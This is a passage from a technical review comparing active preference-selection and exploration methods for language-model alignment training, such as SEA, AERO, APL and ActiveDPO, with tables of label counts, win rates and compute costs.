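A training run uses oracle labels, prompts, sampled answers and computing time, and two runs that match on one of these can differ greatly on the others. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) reports all four for its experiment on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The table gives the amounts for one run.

| Method | Prompts | Sampled answers | Oracle labels | Synthetic labels | GPU-hours |
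|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 64,000 | 128,000 | 64,000 | 0 | 22 |
| COPO, adapted | 64,000 | 192,000 | 64,000 | 0 | 33 |
| SEA | 64,000 | 1,280,000 | 45,300 | 18,700 | 57 |
| AERO | 64,000 | 1,280,000 | 27,300 | 33,200 | 53 |

A synthetic label comes from reward models that the method trains on the oracle's labels, so it doesn't count against the label budget. All four methods trained on roughly the same number of pairs, but more than half of AERO's labels were synthetic.

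AERO used about 36,700 fewer oracle labels than online DPO but 31 more GPU-hours. It saved nearly 1,200 labels per extra GPU-hour, which is an excellent trade if people supply the labels. These experiments used a reward model as the oracle, which made plain online DPO cheaper.

Selection can also require many more prompts than labels. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024), the model answered at least 2,048 prompts for every 128 pairs sent to the oracle. That many prompts are usually easy to find for general chat but may be harder to find in a specialized field.

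### How an ensemble chooses a pair

Reward models trained separately on the same labels tend to agree where the labels settle the matter and to disagree elsewhere. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, built SEA on this idea. For each prompt, the method works as follows:

1. The language model writes 20 answers.
2. Twenty small reward models score every answer. They share one frozen transformer with 0.4 billion parameters but have separate final layers, which start from different random weights. A penalty holds each one near its starting weights so that they don't all converge on the same scores.
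3. The algorithm picks one reward model at random and takes its highest-scoring answer as the first of the pair.
4. The second answer is the one whose chance of losing to the first the reward models disagree about most.
5. The oracle labels the pair, and both the ensemble and the language model train on the label.

Step 3 is Thompson sampling, a 1933 method for choosing among uncertain options. If 5 of the 20 reward models rank an answer first, it has a 25 percent chance of selection. Answers that might be the best therefore get tried in proportion to how many models rank them first, and the choice becomes more predictable as more models rank the same answer first.

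Step 4 chooses the second answer $y'$ by

$$y' = \underset{b}{\arg\max}\; \operatorname{Var}_k\Big[\sigma\big(r_k(x,y) - r_k(x,b)\big)\Big]$$

where $y$ is the first answer, $b$ runs over the 20 samples, and the variance is taken over the reward models $r_k$. Suppose there are four reward models and three possible rivals. The entries are the predicted chances, in percent, that the first answer wins.

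| Rival | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 95 | 90 | 10 | 5 | 50 |

SEA picks D. All four reward models predict roughly even odds against C, so a label there would mostly record chance. Their predictions against D conflict so strongly that two of the models must be badly wrong, and one label gives evidence about which. The average prediction is the same for C and D, so a single reward model could not distinguish the two cases. The active preference learning (APL) rule of Muldrew and colleagues, which selects for the largest predicted margin, would pick B.

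After the first 1,000 oracle labels, SEA has the oracle label a random 70 percent of the pairs and a randomly chosen reward model from its ensemble label the rest. Only the language model trains on these synthetic labels, because reward models trained on their own judgments would reinforce their own mistakes.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* had earlier compared passive sampling with two ensemble-style rules. Infomax picks the pair of answers whose label should reveal the most, and double Thompson sampling draws both answers by Thompson sampling. The paper improved the reward model but left the language model fixed, so training never made better answers available to choose from. Asghari and colleagues later applied ensemble selection to policy-gradient training at a much larger scale.

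### SEA with 50,000 labels

Liu and colleagues gave every method up to 50,000 labels on TL;DR, the Reddit summarization task. They started from models in the older, open Pythia family with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and ran each experiment with three seeds. They updated the model after every batch of 128 pairs, so a plain run had about 390 updates on fresh answers, whereas most tests of exploration bonuses had three rounds.

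SEA beat plain online DPO at all three model sizes and needed a fifth to a half as many labels to reach the same win rates. It also helped with two other losses, IPO and SLiC, but much less. The same reward model labelled the pairs and determined the win rates.

The experiment also included XPO, which slightly improved the final win rate at 1 billion parameters but fell behind plain online DPO at the larger sizes. This was in one respect a fairer test of XPO than the original three-round experiment, because XPO's theory assumes many rounds, but the bonus still gave no consistent gain. APL learned much faster than plain DPO at 1 billion parameters but had no visible advantage at 6.9 billion.

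The order of the older methods depended on the oracle. When GPT-4o mini supplied the labels for the smallest model, SEA still came first, but XPO ended above plain DPO and APL ended below it. The curves also became noisier.

The ablations, all on the smallest model, separate two sources of SEA's gain. Choosing pairs with the ensemble improved on plain online DPO even without synthetic labels, and adding those labels improved the result again. The variants ranked in the same order when the final system generated several answers and used its reward models to pick one. In that test even the passive version had trained an ensemble, so having one does not by itself explain the benefit of active selection.

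Neither test shows how much of the benefit comes from the disagreement rule, because plain DPO compares two random answers, whereas SEA searches 20 and always includes one that a reward model ranks first. A useful control would pair the answers that the ensemble scores highest and lowest, but Liu and colleagues did not include it. This control would ignore uncertainty and need no extra oracle labels.

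Of the three ways of using the ensemble that were compared, SEA's method of pairing a Thompson-sampled answer with a rival the ensemble disagreed about produced the best final model. Choosing the pair with the most ensemble disagreement came second. Drawing both answers by Thompson sampling came last, partly because it tends to choose two similarly good answers, from which DPO learns little. But it produced the best answers during data collection, which matters when the labels come from users of a live service who have to read both answers.

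### AERO's scores and label counts

SEA decides at random which pairs get a synthetic label. AERO lets the ensemble decide. Each of the 20 reward models votes for its favourite among the 20 answers to a prompt, and AERO computes the vote entropy,

$$\text{VE}(x) = -\sum_j \hat{p}_j \log \hat{p}_j$$

where $\hat{p}_j$ is the share of votes for answer $j$. A unanimous vote gives 0, an even split between two answers gives 0.69, and a wider spread gives more. In each batch of 128 prompts, a thresholding method from image processing divides the prompts into a high-entropy and a low-entropy group.

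AERO sends high-entropy prompts to the oracle, choosing the pair much as SEA does. For the other prompts, the ensemble labels the pair for which its prediction is most confident. AERO also drops pairs for which the individual reward models' predictions are close to even, typically between 29 and 71 percent.

Singhal and colleagues trained three finished chat models on prompts from UltraFeedback. The table gives their final length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the number of oracle labels in brackets (in thousands). Scores with a standard error are averages over three seeds, and the others come from single runs.

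| Model | Before training | Online DPO | COPO, adapted | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 29.71 | 40.47 (38.4) | 38.85 (38.4) | 44.36 (27.3) | 44.39 (18.3) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.14 | 12.85 (64.0) | 12.50 ± 0.41 (64.0) | 14.23 ± 0.21 (45.3) | 15.32 ± 0.38 (31.5) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.06 | 8.81 (64.0) | 11.09 ± 0.46 (64.0) | 11.54 ± 0.50 (45.3) | 11.71 ± 0.43 (27.3) |

On Llama-3-8B, SEA and AERO both score 3.9 points higher than online DPO. With one run of each method, chance is an unlikely explanation only for gaps of about 5 points or more. Both methods also lead on the two smaller models, by 1.4 to 2.9 points, which makes a real gain more plausible. But on each model both are compared with the same single DPO run, so an unusually low DPO score would inflate both leads.

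SEA and AERO are practically tied on both Llama models. On Qwen, AERO leads by 1.1 points, about 2.5 times the standard error across seeds. The choice of benchmark prompts could add as much as one point of error. AERO's more dependable advantage is that it used 30 to 40 percent fewer labels than SEA.

The final scores compare methods after equal numbers of updates. Intermediate checkpoints on Llama-3-8B allow a comparison at roughly equal numbers of oracle labels.

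| Oracle labels | Online DPO | COPO, adapted | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,600 | | | | 40.60 |
| 9,300 | | | 40.56 | |
| 12,500–12,800 | 37.01 | 38.64 | | 40.89 |
| 18,300 | | | 42.07 | 44.39 |
| 25,600–27,300 | 39.48 | 39.22 | 44.36 | |
| 38,400 | 40.47 | 38.85 | | |

With about 12,500 labels, AERO is 3.9 points ahead of DPO, although AERO has had 200 updates and DPO only 100. The extra updates don't explain the lead, because AERO was already 3.6 points ahead after 100 updates each, with about half as many labels. AERO scores as high with 6,600 labels as online DPO does with 38,400. If these single runs are representative, AERO needs about a sixth as many labels to reach that score.

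The results on Arena-Hard are much less favourable. With the benchmark's correction for length and formatting, the Llama-3-8B model scored 17.0 before training. After training it scored 17.7 with online DPO, 17.2 with AERO, 15.8 with SEA and 15.1 with COPO, each with an uncertainty of about 1.5 points. All four methods had gained at least 9 points on AlpacaEval 2, but none clearly improved on the starting model on Arena-Hard. The AlpacaEval 2 gains may therefore reflect a style that its judge scores highly. Singhal and colleagues conclude that Arena-Hard doesn't separate the methods.

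### COPO at equal labels

COPO, the method with a count-based bonus, used the same number of labels as online DPO in this study. On every model, COPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO in some comparisons and a lower one in others.

| Model | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | +1.6 | −0.3 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.3 | +0.3 | +2.3 |

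COPO's final lead over DPO is largest on Llama-3.2-1B, but much of it comes from the DPO run's late drop from 10.16 at the second checkpoint to 8.81 at the end. COPO's three-run average is 0.9 points higher than DPO's best checkpoint.

The adapted version of COPO differs considerably from the original, which took two of its three candidate answers from a dataset. In the adapted version, the model writes all three, a learned ensemble chooses two, and the oracle labels that pair once, so COPO uses the same number of preference labels as the other methods.

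The network that estimates the counts also stays fixed after training on 5,000 answers from the starting model. The bonus therefore rewards answers unlike the starting model's, even if the oracle has since labeled many similar ones. A version that kept updating the counts did slightly worse. These results do not support the idea that the count-based bonus helps at equal numbers of labels, but they are not a close replication of the original experiment.

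### What AERO's controls isolate

AERO differs from online DPO in the number of sampled answers, the choice of pairs, the choice of prompts to label and the use of synthetic labels. The random-routing control differs from AERO only in picking at random which prompts go to the oracle. It sends the oracle the same share of prompts and keeps the 20 sampled answers, the rules for choosing pairs, the filter and the synthetic labels.

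On Llama-3.2-1B, AERO had a higher average win rate than this control at every label count and did better over the whole budget range in all three matched pairs of seeds. If the methods were equally good, AERO would win all three by chance one time in eight, so the evidence is modest. The control also gets worse synthetic labels, because random routing leaves the ensemble to label many of the prompts its members disagree about, so AERO's advantage may come from using oracle labels well, avoiding bad synthetic labels, or both.

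Another test kept the disagreement ranking but sent a fixed share of each batch to the oracle. Win rates are percentages, measured against the starting model on held-out prompts with the training oracle as judge. Each fixed share was run with one seed, and AERO was run with three.

| Share of prompts sent to the oracle | Oracle labels | Final win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 10,400 | 66.2 |
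| 25 percent | 16,700 | 65.6 |
| AERO's automatic share, about 46 percent | 26,900–27,600 | 63.8–64.6 |
| 65 percent | 39,800 | 66.8 |

Nearly four times as many labels raised the win rate by only 0.6 points, and AERO's automatic threshold gave the lowest scores. By this stage, the number of oracle labels seems to have had little effect. About 10,000 labels may be enough to train a useful reward ensemble, which can then label the rest.

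If so, the simpler recipe of Tang and colleagues, which fits one preference model to a fixed set of labels without active selection, might work nearly as well as AERO. Nobody has compared the two at 10,000 labels.

The synthetic labels need not be very accurate. Singhal and colleagues checked 6,381 of the ensemble's labels from the first 100 updates against the oracle's, and 76.4 percent matched. These were the labels in which the ensemble was most confident, yet nearly a quarter were wrong. The oracle always prefers the answer with the higher score, so the errors cannot come from randomness in its labels. With human raters, whose labels vary, the ensemble might learn more slowly and make more mistakes.

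### The largest-margin rule at a few hundred labels

APL relies on the language model's own implicit reward, the quantity $h$ in the DPO loss, and needs no separate reward model. For each prompt it samples two answers and computes

$$m(x, y_1, y_2) = \big|h(x,y_1) - h(x,y_2)\big|$$

The oracle labels the pairs with the largest $m$, whose outcomes the model predicts most confidently. Muldrew and colleagues reasoned that confident mistakes have a large effect on training, and that an untrained model makes many of them. An optional first step keeps only the prompts with the highest entropy, those to which the model's answers vary most.

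They tested the rule on two models with about 800 million parameters. One completed IMDB film reviews in a positive tone, and the other summarized Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. GPT-4 labelled the pairs and judged the results. The win rates are percentages against the starting model for IMDB and against a human-written summary for TL;DR. They are averaged over nine seeds, with standard errors of about one point or less.

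| Task | Labels | Random pairs | Largest margin | Entropy, then margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 256 | 76 | 82 | 81 |
| IMDB | 512 | 84 | 87 | 89 |
| IMDB | 768 | 88 | 90 | 92 |
| TL;DR | 256 | 55 | 56 | 55 |
| TL;DR | 384 | 55 | 58 | 59 |
| TL;DR | 512 | 56 | 60 | 59 |

The gain is clear on IMDB, where the combined rule does as well with 512 labels as random selection does with 768. In the first round of 128 labels, the choice of rule makes no real difference, as expected, because the model has not yet learned anything about the oracle's preferences.

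These conditions favour careful selection. Labels were extremely scarce, so even a small difference in the data could have a large effect. The models were also weak, and after each round Muldrew and colleagues restarted from the original model and trained it on all labels so far for 50 or 70 passes.

### Random selection with recent models

Oh and colleagues tested the two-step version of APL, which selects by entropy and then by margin, on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. They compared it with random selection, using the same label budget, starting model and number of updates. Each run had 625 updates with batches of 64 and used every sample four times, so it needed about 10,000 labels.

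The tasks were harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The oracles ranged from DeBERTa, an older and weaker reward model, to OpenAI's GPT-5. Each experiment's oracle also judged the win rate against the starting model. Oh and colleagues measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to check whether training had damaged the model.

Their tables contain 27 comparisons, each over three seeds. Active selection had the higher win rate in 10 of them and random selection in the other 17. In the next table, "collapse" means that average benchmark accuracy fell by more than 9 points.

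| Oracle | Comparisons | Active selection ahead | Of these, cases where random selection collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver, a safety reward model | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| DeBERTa | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Skywork | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 family | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Excluding the collapses, active selection was ahead in only four comparisons, by 0.3 to 2.0 points. With GPT-5 models as the oracle, random selection did better in all six comparisons, by 3 to 19 points, so "no consistent gain" understates active selection's losses with the strongest oracles. On general instructions labelled by the full GPT-5 model, Qwen2.5-7B trained with active selection made no measurable progress, beating its starting model only 49.0 percent of the time, while the model trained with random selection did so 54.7 percent of the time.

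Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle of collecting labels and updating the model, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. This twentyfold difference is specific to the implementation, which generated and scored a large pool of candidates. AERO used about 2.4 times as much GPU time as online DPO.

The best evidence for active selection is that it prevented some collapses on Gemma-2B. In the harmlessness task, random selection lowered the model's benchmark accuracy by an average of 9.6 points with Beaver as the oracle and 12.4 points with DeBERTa. Active selection changed it by +0.1 and −0.4 points. In one Gemma-2B run against Beaver, the model eventually gave only empty answers while its win rate rose above 70 percent. Xiong and colleagues warned of this failure with safety rewards.

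Those averages probably come from very few bad runs. The drop of 9.6 points has a standard deviation of 15.9 across three seeds, about what one collapse and two normal runs would produce. Active selection also collapsed on general instructions, losing more than 9 points of accuracy with Llama-3.2-3B under DeBERTa and with both Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B under Skywork. Across all 27 comparisons, random selection collapsed in six and active selection in three. If each case reflects one bad run out of three, the difference between six and three bad runs out of 81 per method could easily be chance.

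### ActiveDPO

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, choose pairs by how differently they would change the language model. For each pair, they compute

$$u = \sqrt{\varphi^\top V^{-1} \varphi}, \qquad \varphi = \nabla h(x,y_1) - \nabla h(x,y_2)$$

where $\nabla h$ is the gradient of the implicit reward with respect to the model's weights and $V$ sums $\varphi\varphi^\top$ over the pairs chosen so far. The score is high when a pair would push the weights in a direction that earlier labels have not. It has the same form as the uncertainty in DEPO but uses the current model's gradients in place of a frozen model's features.

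A full gradient has billions of entries, so the method computes the gradient only for a small set of added weights and compresses it to 8,192 numbers with a random projection. It also scales every gradient to the same magnitude, because short answers tend to have larger gradients and would otherwise dominate the selection.

The experiments used Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on summarization and long-form question answering. In each round the model wrote three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 3,000 possible pairs, of which the oracle labelled 50. ActiveDPO generally reached the highest average reward. APL did well on Gemma-2B but did worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B. Lin and colleagues suggest that once the implicit reward becomes accurate, the model already ranks most of the pairs with the largest margins correctly.

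The reward model that supplied the labels also graded the answers, on only 100 prompts per task. For question answering, this model was DeBERTa, which Oh and colleagues used as the weak oracle in their tests. ActiveDPO's gains therefore show that it learned one reward model's preferences faster from very few labels. Lin and colleagues add that selection rules tend to perform more alike on larger models and noisier data. In one of their tests, ActiveDPO's lead had nearly vanished by the last round.

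### Design differences that could explain the disagreement

The studies mostly agree about the largest-margin rule. It helped models with about a billion parameters, made no difference to a 6.9-billion-parameter model in the SEA experiments, did worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B, and gave no consistent gain on the four newer models. The results of Oh and colleagues therefore don't contradict those for SEA and AERO, which choose pairs by disagreement. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method and list this as a limitation.

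The stated reason for the margin rule is also weaker than it looks. Suppose the model predicts that one answer will win with probability $p$, and the oracle agrees with such predictions a fraction $a$ of the time. The DPO gradient has a weight of $1-p$ when the model is right and $p$ when it is wrong, so the average weight is

$$a(1-p) + (1-a)\,p$$

The average weight is always one half for a predicted tie. For a confident prediction with $p = 0.95$, the average weight is 0.41 if the model is right 60 percent of the time and 0.10 if the model is right 95 percent of the time. Confident pairs have a larger average weight than predicted ties only if the model is wrong about them more often than right. The rule's early success probably had another cause, perhaps that answers with a large margin differ more in content and so give DPO a clearer contrast to learn from.

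The best pair for training a language model may be a poor one for training a reward model. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) selects pairs by combining the uncertainty of the predicted label with how much a pair adds to those already labelled. Over 50 runs on human preference data, the combination produced more accurate reward models than either criterion alone, although uncertainty alone eventually caught up. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which builds datasets for later training, gets strong results from fewer labels by favouring pairs with a large predicted gap in quality.

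SEA and AERO can benefit from both kinds of pair because each oracle label trains the language model directly and also improves an ensemble, which then searches 20 answers per prompt and labels more pairs. A disputed pair that does little to train the language model directly can therefore still help by improving later synthetic labels. In APL, a label trains only the language model.

Oh and colleagues instead suggest that random pairs are hard to improve on because modern models already produce such varied and informative answers. This may be part of the reason, but it doesn't fit AERO well, because Singhal and colleagues started from finished chat models of about the same generation and the ensemble methods still scored higher than random pairs on AlpacaEval 2.

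The choice of oracle may also matter. SEA's main experiments and all of AERO's used a reward model whose preferences are always consistent, which suits an ensemble that must learn them from a few thousand labels. SEA also did best with GPT-4o mini as the oracle, but only in one test on a small model.

The label savings can so far be attributed only to sampling, reward modelling and selection together, because no experiment has isolated the effect of active selection. A full control would match AERO by sampling 20 answers per prompt, training the same ensemble and using the same number of synthetic labels, but would choose both the prompts and the pairs for the oracle at random. AERO's random-routing control randomizes the prompts but still picks the disputed pairs, and SEA's passive version with an ensemble has no synthetic labels.

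## Exploration in policy-gradient training with a reward model

Policy-gradient training can explore by choosing more informative pairs for the oracle to label, which improves the reward model, or by adding a novelty bonus to the language model's reward. Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind took the first approach and matched offline training on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. They do not report how much of that reduction comes from exploration and how much from plain online training. In the few experiments that add a novelty bonus to PPO, answers became more varied but quality improved only slightly.

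### Four ways to use 200,000 labels

The language model was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma trained on example answers but not on preferences. The oracle was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human choices. Asghari and colleagues took prompts from an internal collection that covers writing, coding, mathematics and many other tasks, using 200,000 for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final test. Each training prompt received one label, and the labels arrived in batches of 64.

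| Arm | Model that writes the labelled answers | When training happens | Pair sent to the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | After all labels are in | Two random answers |
| Periodic | Latest model, replaced every 25,600 labels | From scratch at each replacement, on all labels so far | Two random answers |
| Online | Current model | After every 64 labels | A random two of 16 answers |
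| Online with exploration | Current model | After every 64 labels | The most disputed two of 16 answers |

Some of the online arm's advantage over the offline arm may come from its heavier use of the reward model, not just from fresher labels. After each batch, the online arm updates the language model twice. The first update uses each prompt's labelled pair, plus the answers with the highest and lowest predicted rewards among its 16. The second uses 64 more prompts without labels and takes two pairs from each, matching answers with high predicted rewards against answers with low ones. The online arm generates 2,048 answers for every 64 labels, while the offline arm trains its language model on random pairs.

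### The update rule and the affirmative nudge

For an answer $y$ and a rival $y'$, the online arms change the language model's weights in the direction

$$\Big(p(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\Big)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \; - \; \beta\, \nabla\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\bar{\pi} \,\|\, \pi\big)$$

Here $p$ is the reward model's predicted probability that $y$ wins, and $\bar{\pi}$ is the "anchor", a model whose weights are a running average of recent weights. The penalty slows the model's changes but doesn't tie it to its starting point, because the anchor moves too. The small positive constant $\epsilon$ is the "affirmative nudge".

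The update uses every pair twice, once in each order. If the reward model assigns $y$ a 70 percent chance of winning, the weights on the two answers are +0.20 and −0.20 when $\epsilon$ is 0. With an illustrative $\epsilon$ of 0.05, they become +0.25 and −0.15.

Without the nudge, online training improved for a while and then got sharply worse. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse, but Asghari and colleagues found that both gave lower win rates than the nudge did.

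The nudge changes the average gradient because these experiments sample each token (a word or part of a word) from only the five most likely. In REINFORCE with ordinary sampling, adding a constant to every weight leaves the average gradient unchanged, because probabilities must sum to one and the upward pushes cancel. With top-five sampling, the nudge on average raises the combined probability of those five tokens at the expense of all the others. That would keep the model from drifting into unlikely text, which may be how the nudge prevents the collapse.

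If so, the nudge discourages variety, which is the opposite of what an exploration bonus does. DENPO's stabilizing term, which raises the probability of the model's own recent answers, has a similar effect. Both online arms use the nudge, so it cannot explain a difference between them. The offline arm's update rule lacks it, so the nudge may account for part of the tenfold saving.

### The uncertainty model and the choice of pair

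The exploring arm needs to know which labels its reward model can't yet predict. It adds 100 small reward predictors to the main one, all reading the same internal representation of the prompt and answer. The predicted reward from member $z$ is

$$r_z(x,y) = r_0(x,y) + f_z(x,y) + g_z(x,y)$$

where $r_0$ is the main prediction, $f_z$ is a random network that never changes, and $g_z$ is a network that training adjusts to fit the labels. For answers like those already labelled, $g_z$ learns to cancel the random part, so the 100 members come to agree. For unfamiliar answers, the random parts remain and the members disagree. All members train on the same labels, so their differences come entirely from their random starting weights. The additions increase the number of parameters by well under 5 percent.

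For each prompt, the language model writes 16 answers, which form 120 possible pairs. The algorithm sends the oracle the pair whose predicted outcome has the largest variance across the 100 members. SEA measured disagreement the same way but required the pair to include the answer a reward model scored highest. The algorithm here lacks this requirement, so it can select two poor answers.

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." A label for the first pair would give almost no information about which verdict is right. Asghari and colleagues chose these pairs with the initial reward model, before training it on any labels. At that stage, the disagreement comes only from random networks, so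 the rule mostly selects answers with very different internal representations. Some of its early benefit may therefore come from contrast between the answers rather than from learned uncertainty.

### How much of the saving comes from exploration

The more than tenfold saving compares the exploring arm with the offline arm. If $n$ is the number of labels that an arm needs to reach a given win rate, the saving is the product of two factors:

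$$\frac{n_{\text{offline}}}{n_{\text{exploring}}} = \frac{n_{\text{offline}}}{n_{\text{online}}} \times \frac{n_{\text{online}}}{n_{\text{exploring}}}$$

The last factor is what exploration adds to plain online training. The paper plots a curve for each arm, but its text gives a number only for the product of the two factors. Each factor could be a little over 3, or plain online training could save a factor of five and exploration a further factor of about two. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, describes plain online and periodic training as helping without closing the gap. Exploration therefore seems to save some labels, but the paper's text does not support any particular figure.

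The two online arms also differ in the reward model's head, the final part that turns the internal representation into a score. The plain arm uses a single linear layer, while the exploring arm uses a small network with two hidden layers. Asghari and colleagues say the larger head "did not improve" the other algorithms, but they give no scores for that test.

Exploration also directly changes the pairs used to train the language model. In both arms, the labelled pairs make up half the pairs in the first of the two policy updates. The plain arm labels two random answers, while the exploring arm labels the two most disputed. Disputed pairs may improve the language model more just because their answers differ more, even if their labels are no more useful to the reward model. One could separate the effects by labelling the disputed pair but updating the language model with a random one.

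The paper mentions neither repeated runs nor error bars. With 1,000 test prompts, the standard error of a win rate is at most 1.6 points, but the variation between seeds is unknown. This matters especially for label savings, because a small error in win rate becomes a large error in the number of labels needed to reach it when the curve rises slowly.

The simulator that supplied the labels also served as the judge. Asghari and colleagues developed all four arms by trial and error, and say they do not aim to give enough detail for others to reproduce the results. The experiment is still the largest test of active selection described here, with far more labels and a wider range of prompts than the tests of SEA and AERO.

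### The projected thousandfold saving

The paper also projects that one million labels with exploration would match one billion labels offline. This figure comes from fitting a curve to the win rates of each arm,

$$w(n) = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

and extending both curves. The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between arms, and $b$ determines how fast the chance of losing to the starting model falls as labels accumulate.

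Under this formula, the saving grows as a power of the number of labels. For it to rise from about 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at one million, $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for the exploring arm as for the offline arm. If this ratio were 15 percent lower or higher, the projected saving at one million labels would be about 280 or 3,600, respectively.

The projection extends the exploring curve to five times the largest number of labels tested, and the offline curve to 5,000 times. The formula also assumes that both arms approach a win rate of 100 percent. If either levels off below that, as reward models of limited size often do, the projection fails. Even a correct projection wouldn't show how the gain over plain online training would grow, because it compares exploration with offline training.

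### The 2024 study with a fixed language model

Three members of the same team had already reported a tenfold saving in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, which trained only the reward model. The language model, Gemini Nano, wrote 100 answers to each prompt from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. An exploration rule chose two of them, and a simulator based on Gemini Pro labelled the pair. For evaluation, the reward model selected the highest-scoring of 100 new answers, and the simulator compared it with a single answer from Gemini Nano. The results are averages over five seeds.

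Double Thompson sampling, which draws two answers according to their chances of being the best, needed about a tenth as many labels to match what passive sampling achieved with 30,000. But passive sampling in this experiment is closer to offline training than to plain online training, because its random pairs remain typical of the starting model throughout, even though the test depends on ranking the best of 100 answers. In an online run, the model that generates the random pairs gradually improves, even without an exploration rule.

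The study's Boltzmann rule is a better stand-in for plain online training. It favours answers that a single reward model scores highly and ignores uncertainty. It did best at low temperatures, where it almost always chose from the top-scoring answers. Double Thompson sampling did much better, although both rules chose from 100 answers. The ensemble was no better than the single model at predicting individual labels, so greater accuracy does not explain its advantage. This is the clearest evidence in the DeepMind work that uncertainty itself is useful, although the text gives no exact saving over the Boltzmann rule.

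The study also tested infomax, which picks the pair with the largest variance. Infomax learned quickly at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. The paper suggests that infomax keeps using labels on answers already known to be poor.

The 2026 algorithm nevertheless uses the infomax rule. The weakness may matter less when the language model is improving, because fewer of its 16 answers are poor. In the SEA experiments, which used DPO, double Thompson sampling produced the worst final model of the three ensemble rules tested. The best way to choose pairs therefore seems to depend on how the language model learns from them.

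### Curiosity bonuses with PPO

Adding a bonus to the language model's reward is closer to the methods tested with DPO. The theory for policy-gradient training also covers collecting new labels. In *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024) analyse an algorithm that adds a fixed bonus to actions whose features are poorly covered by past data. After each phase, the algorithm collects comparisons between its own behaviour and a baseline model's, then refits the reward. They prove that it can need labels for only a small fraction of the behaviour it samples, because it can reuse one reward estimate for many policy updates.

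The main practical test of exploration against plain PPO is *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which trains the reward model once and then keeps it fixed, with no new labels. Exploration can therefore help the language model find answers with high scores, but it can't correct the reward model's mistakes.

The exploration bonus is the error of a small network that predicts the reference model's next internal state from the text so far and the chosen token. This error is an extra reward for that token. As similar text recurs, the predictions improve and the bonus shrinks. The bonus applies only when the model chooses a token other than its most likely one, which happens about 20 percent of the time.

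Sun and colleagues trained four models on Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and four on general instructions (UltraFeedback), with and without the bonus. The table's first two pairs of score columns give the average score from the reward model used in training. The last pair gives MT-Bench scores out of 10, judged by GPT-4, for the models trained on UltraFeedback.

| Model | TL;DR, PPO | TL;DR, with bonus | UltraFeedback, PPO | UltraFeedback, with bonus | MT-Bench, PPO | MT-Bench, with bonus |
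|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.90 | 0.95 | −1.01 | −0.90 | 5.35 | 5.68 |
| Gemma-7B | 2.02 | 2.02 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 5.75 | 5.96 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.14 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 3.71 | 4.18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.33 | 3.49 | 1.35 | 1.43 | 5.98 | 6.08 |

The average gain in reward is 0.05. On the Bradley-Terry scale, an answer with that advantage wins about 51 percent of the time. The gain in variety is much clearer, as the share of distinct word sequences rose in all eight comparisons, by 9 to 40 percent.

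The MT-Bench scores are more encouraging, because all four models scored higher with the bonus and the judge was not the reward model used in training. If the bonus had no effect, all four scores would rise by chance one time in 16. However, MT-Bench has only 80 conversations, and the paper does not report how much the scores vary between training runs.

The ablations, all on Gemma-2B, suggest that the bonus must be limited to some tokens. Applying it to every token lowered the TL;DR reward from 0.95 to 0.88, slightly below plain PPO, and produced about the same variety as the 20 percent rule. The bonus increased variety without lowering the reward at both KL penalty strengths and both sampling temperatures tested.

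In one run on TL;DR, training with the bonus reached a comparable reward by step 2,500, versus step 4,640 without it. That would usefully reduce computing time, but it saves no preference labels because both runs used the same finished reward model.

### Diversity rewards with GRPO

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang et al., 2025) reports larger gains from a method called Darling. Darling samples eight answers to each prompt and multiplies each answer's reward by the share of the other seven that a trained classifier judges to differ from it in meaning. This rewards an answer for differing from the others in its group, whether or not the model has written similar answers before. The reward model again stays fixed.

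On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 48.7 percent with plain GRPO to 55.2 percent with Darling. But Darling also drops GRPO's division of rewards by their standard deviation within each group. When eight answers score almost the same, that division turns tiny, noisy differences into large ones. The paper's ablation separates the effects of the two changes.

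| Reward | With the division | Without the division |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7 | 52.6 |
| Quality times difference in wording | 48.5 | 53.8 |
| Quality times difference in meaning | 51.6 | 55.2 |

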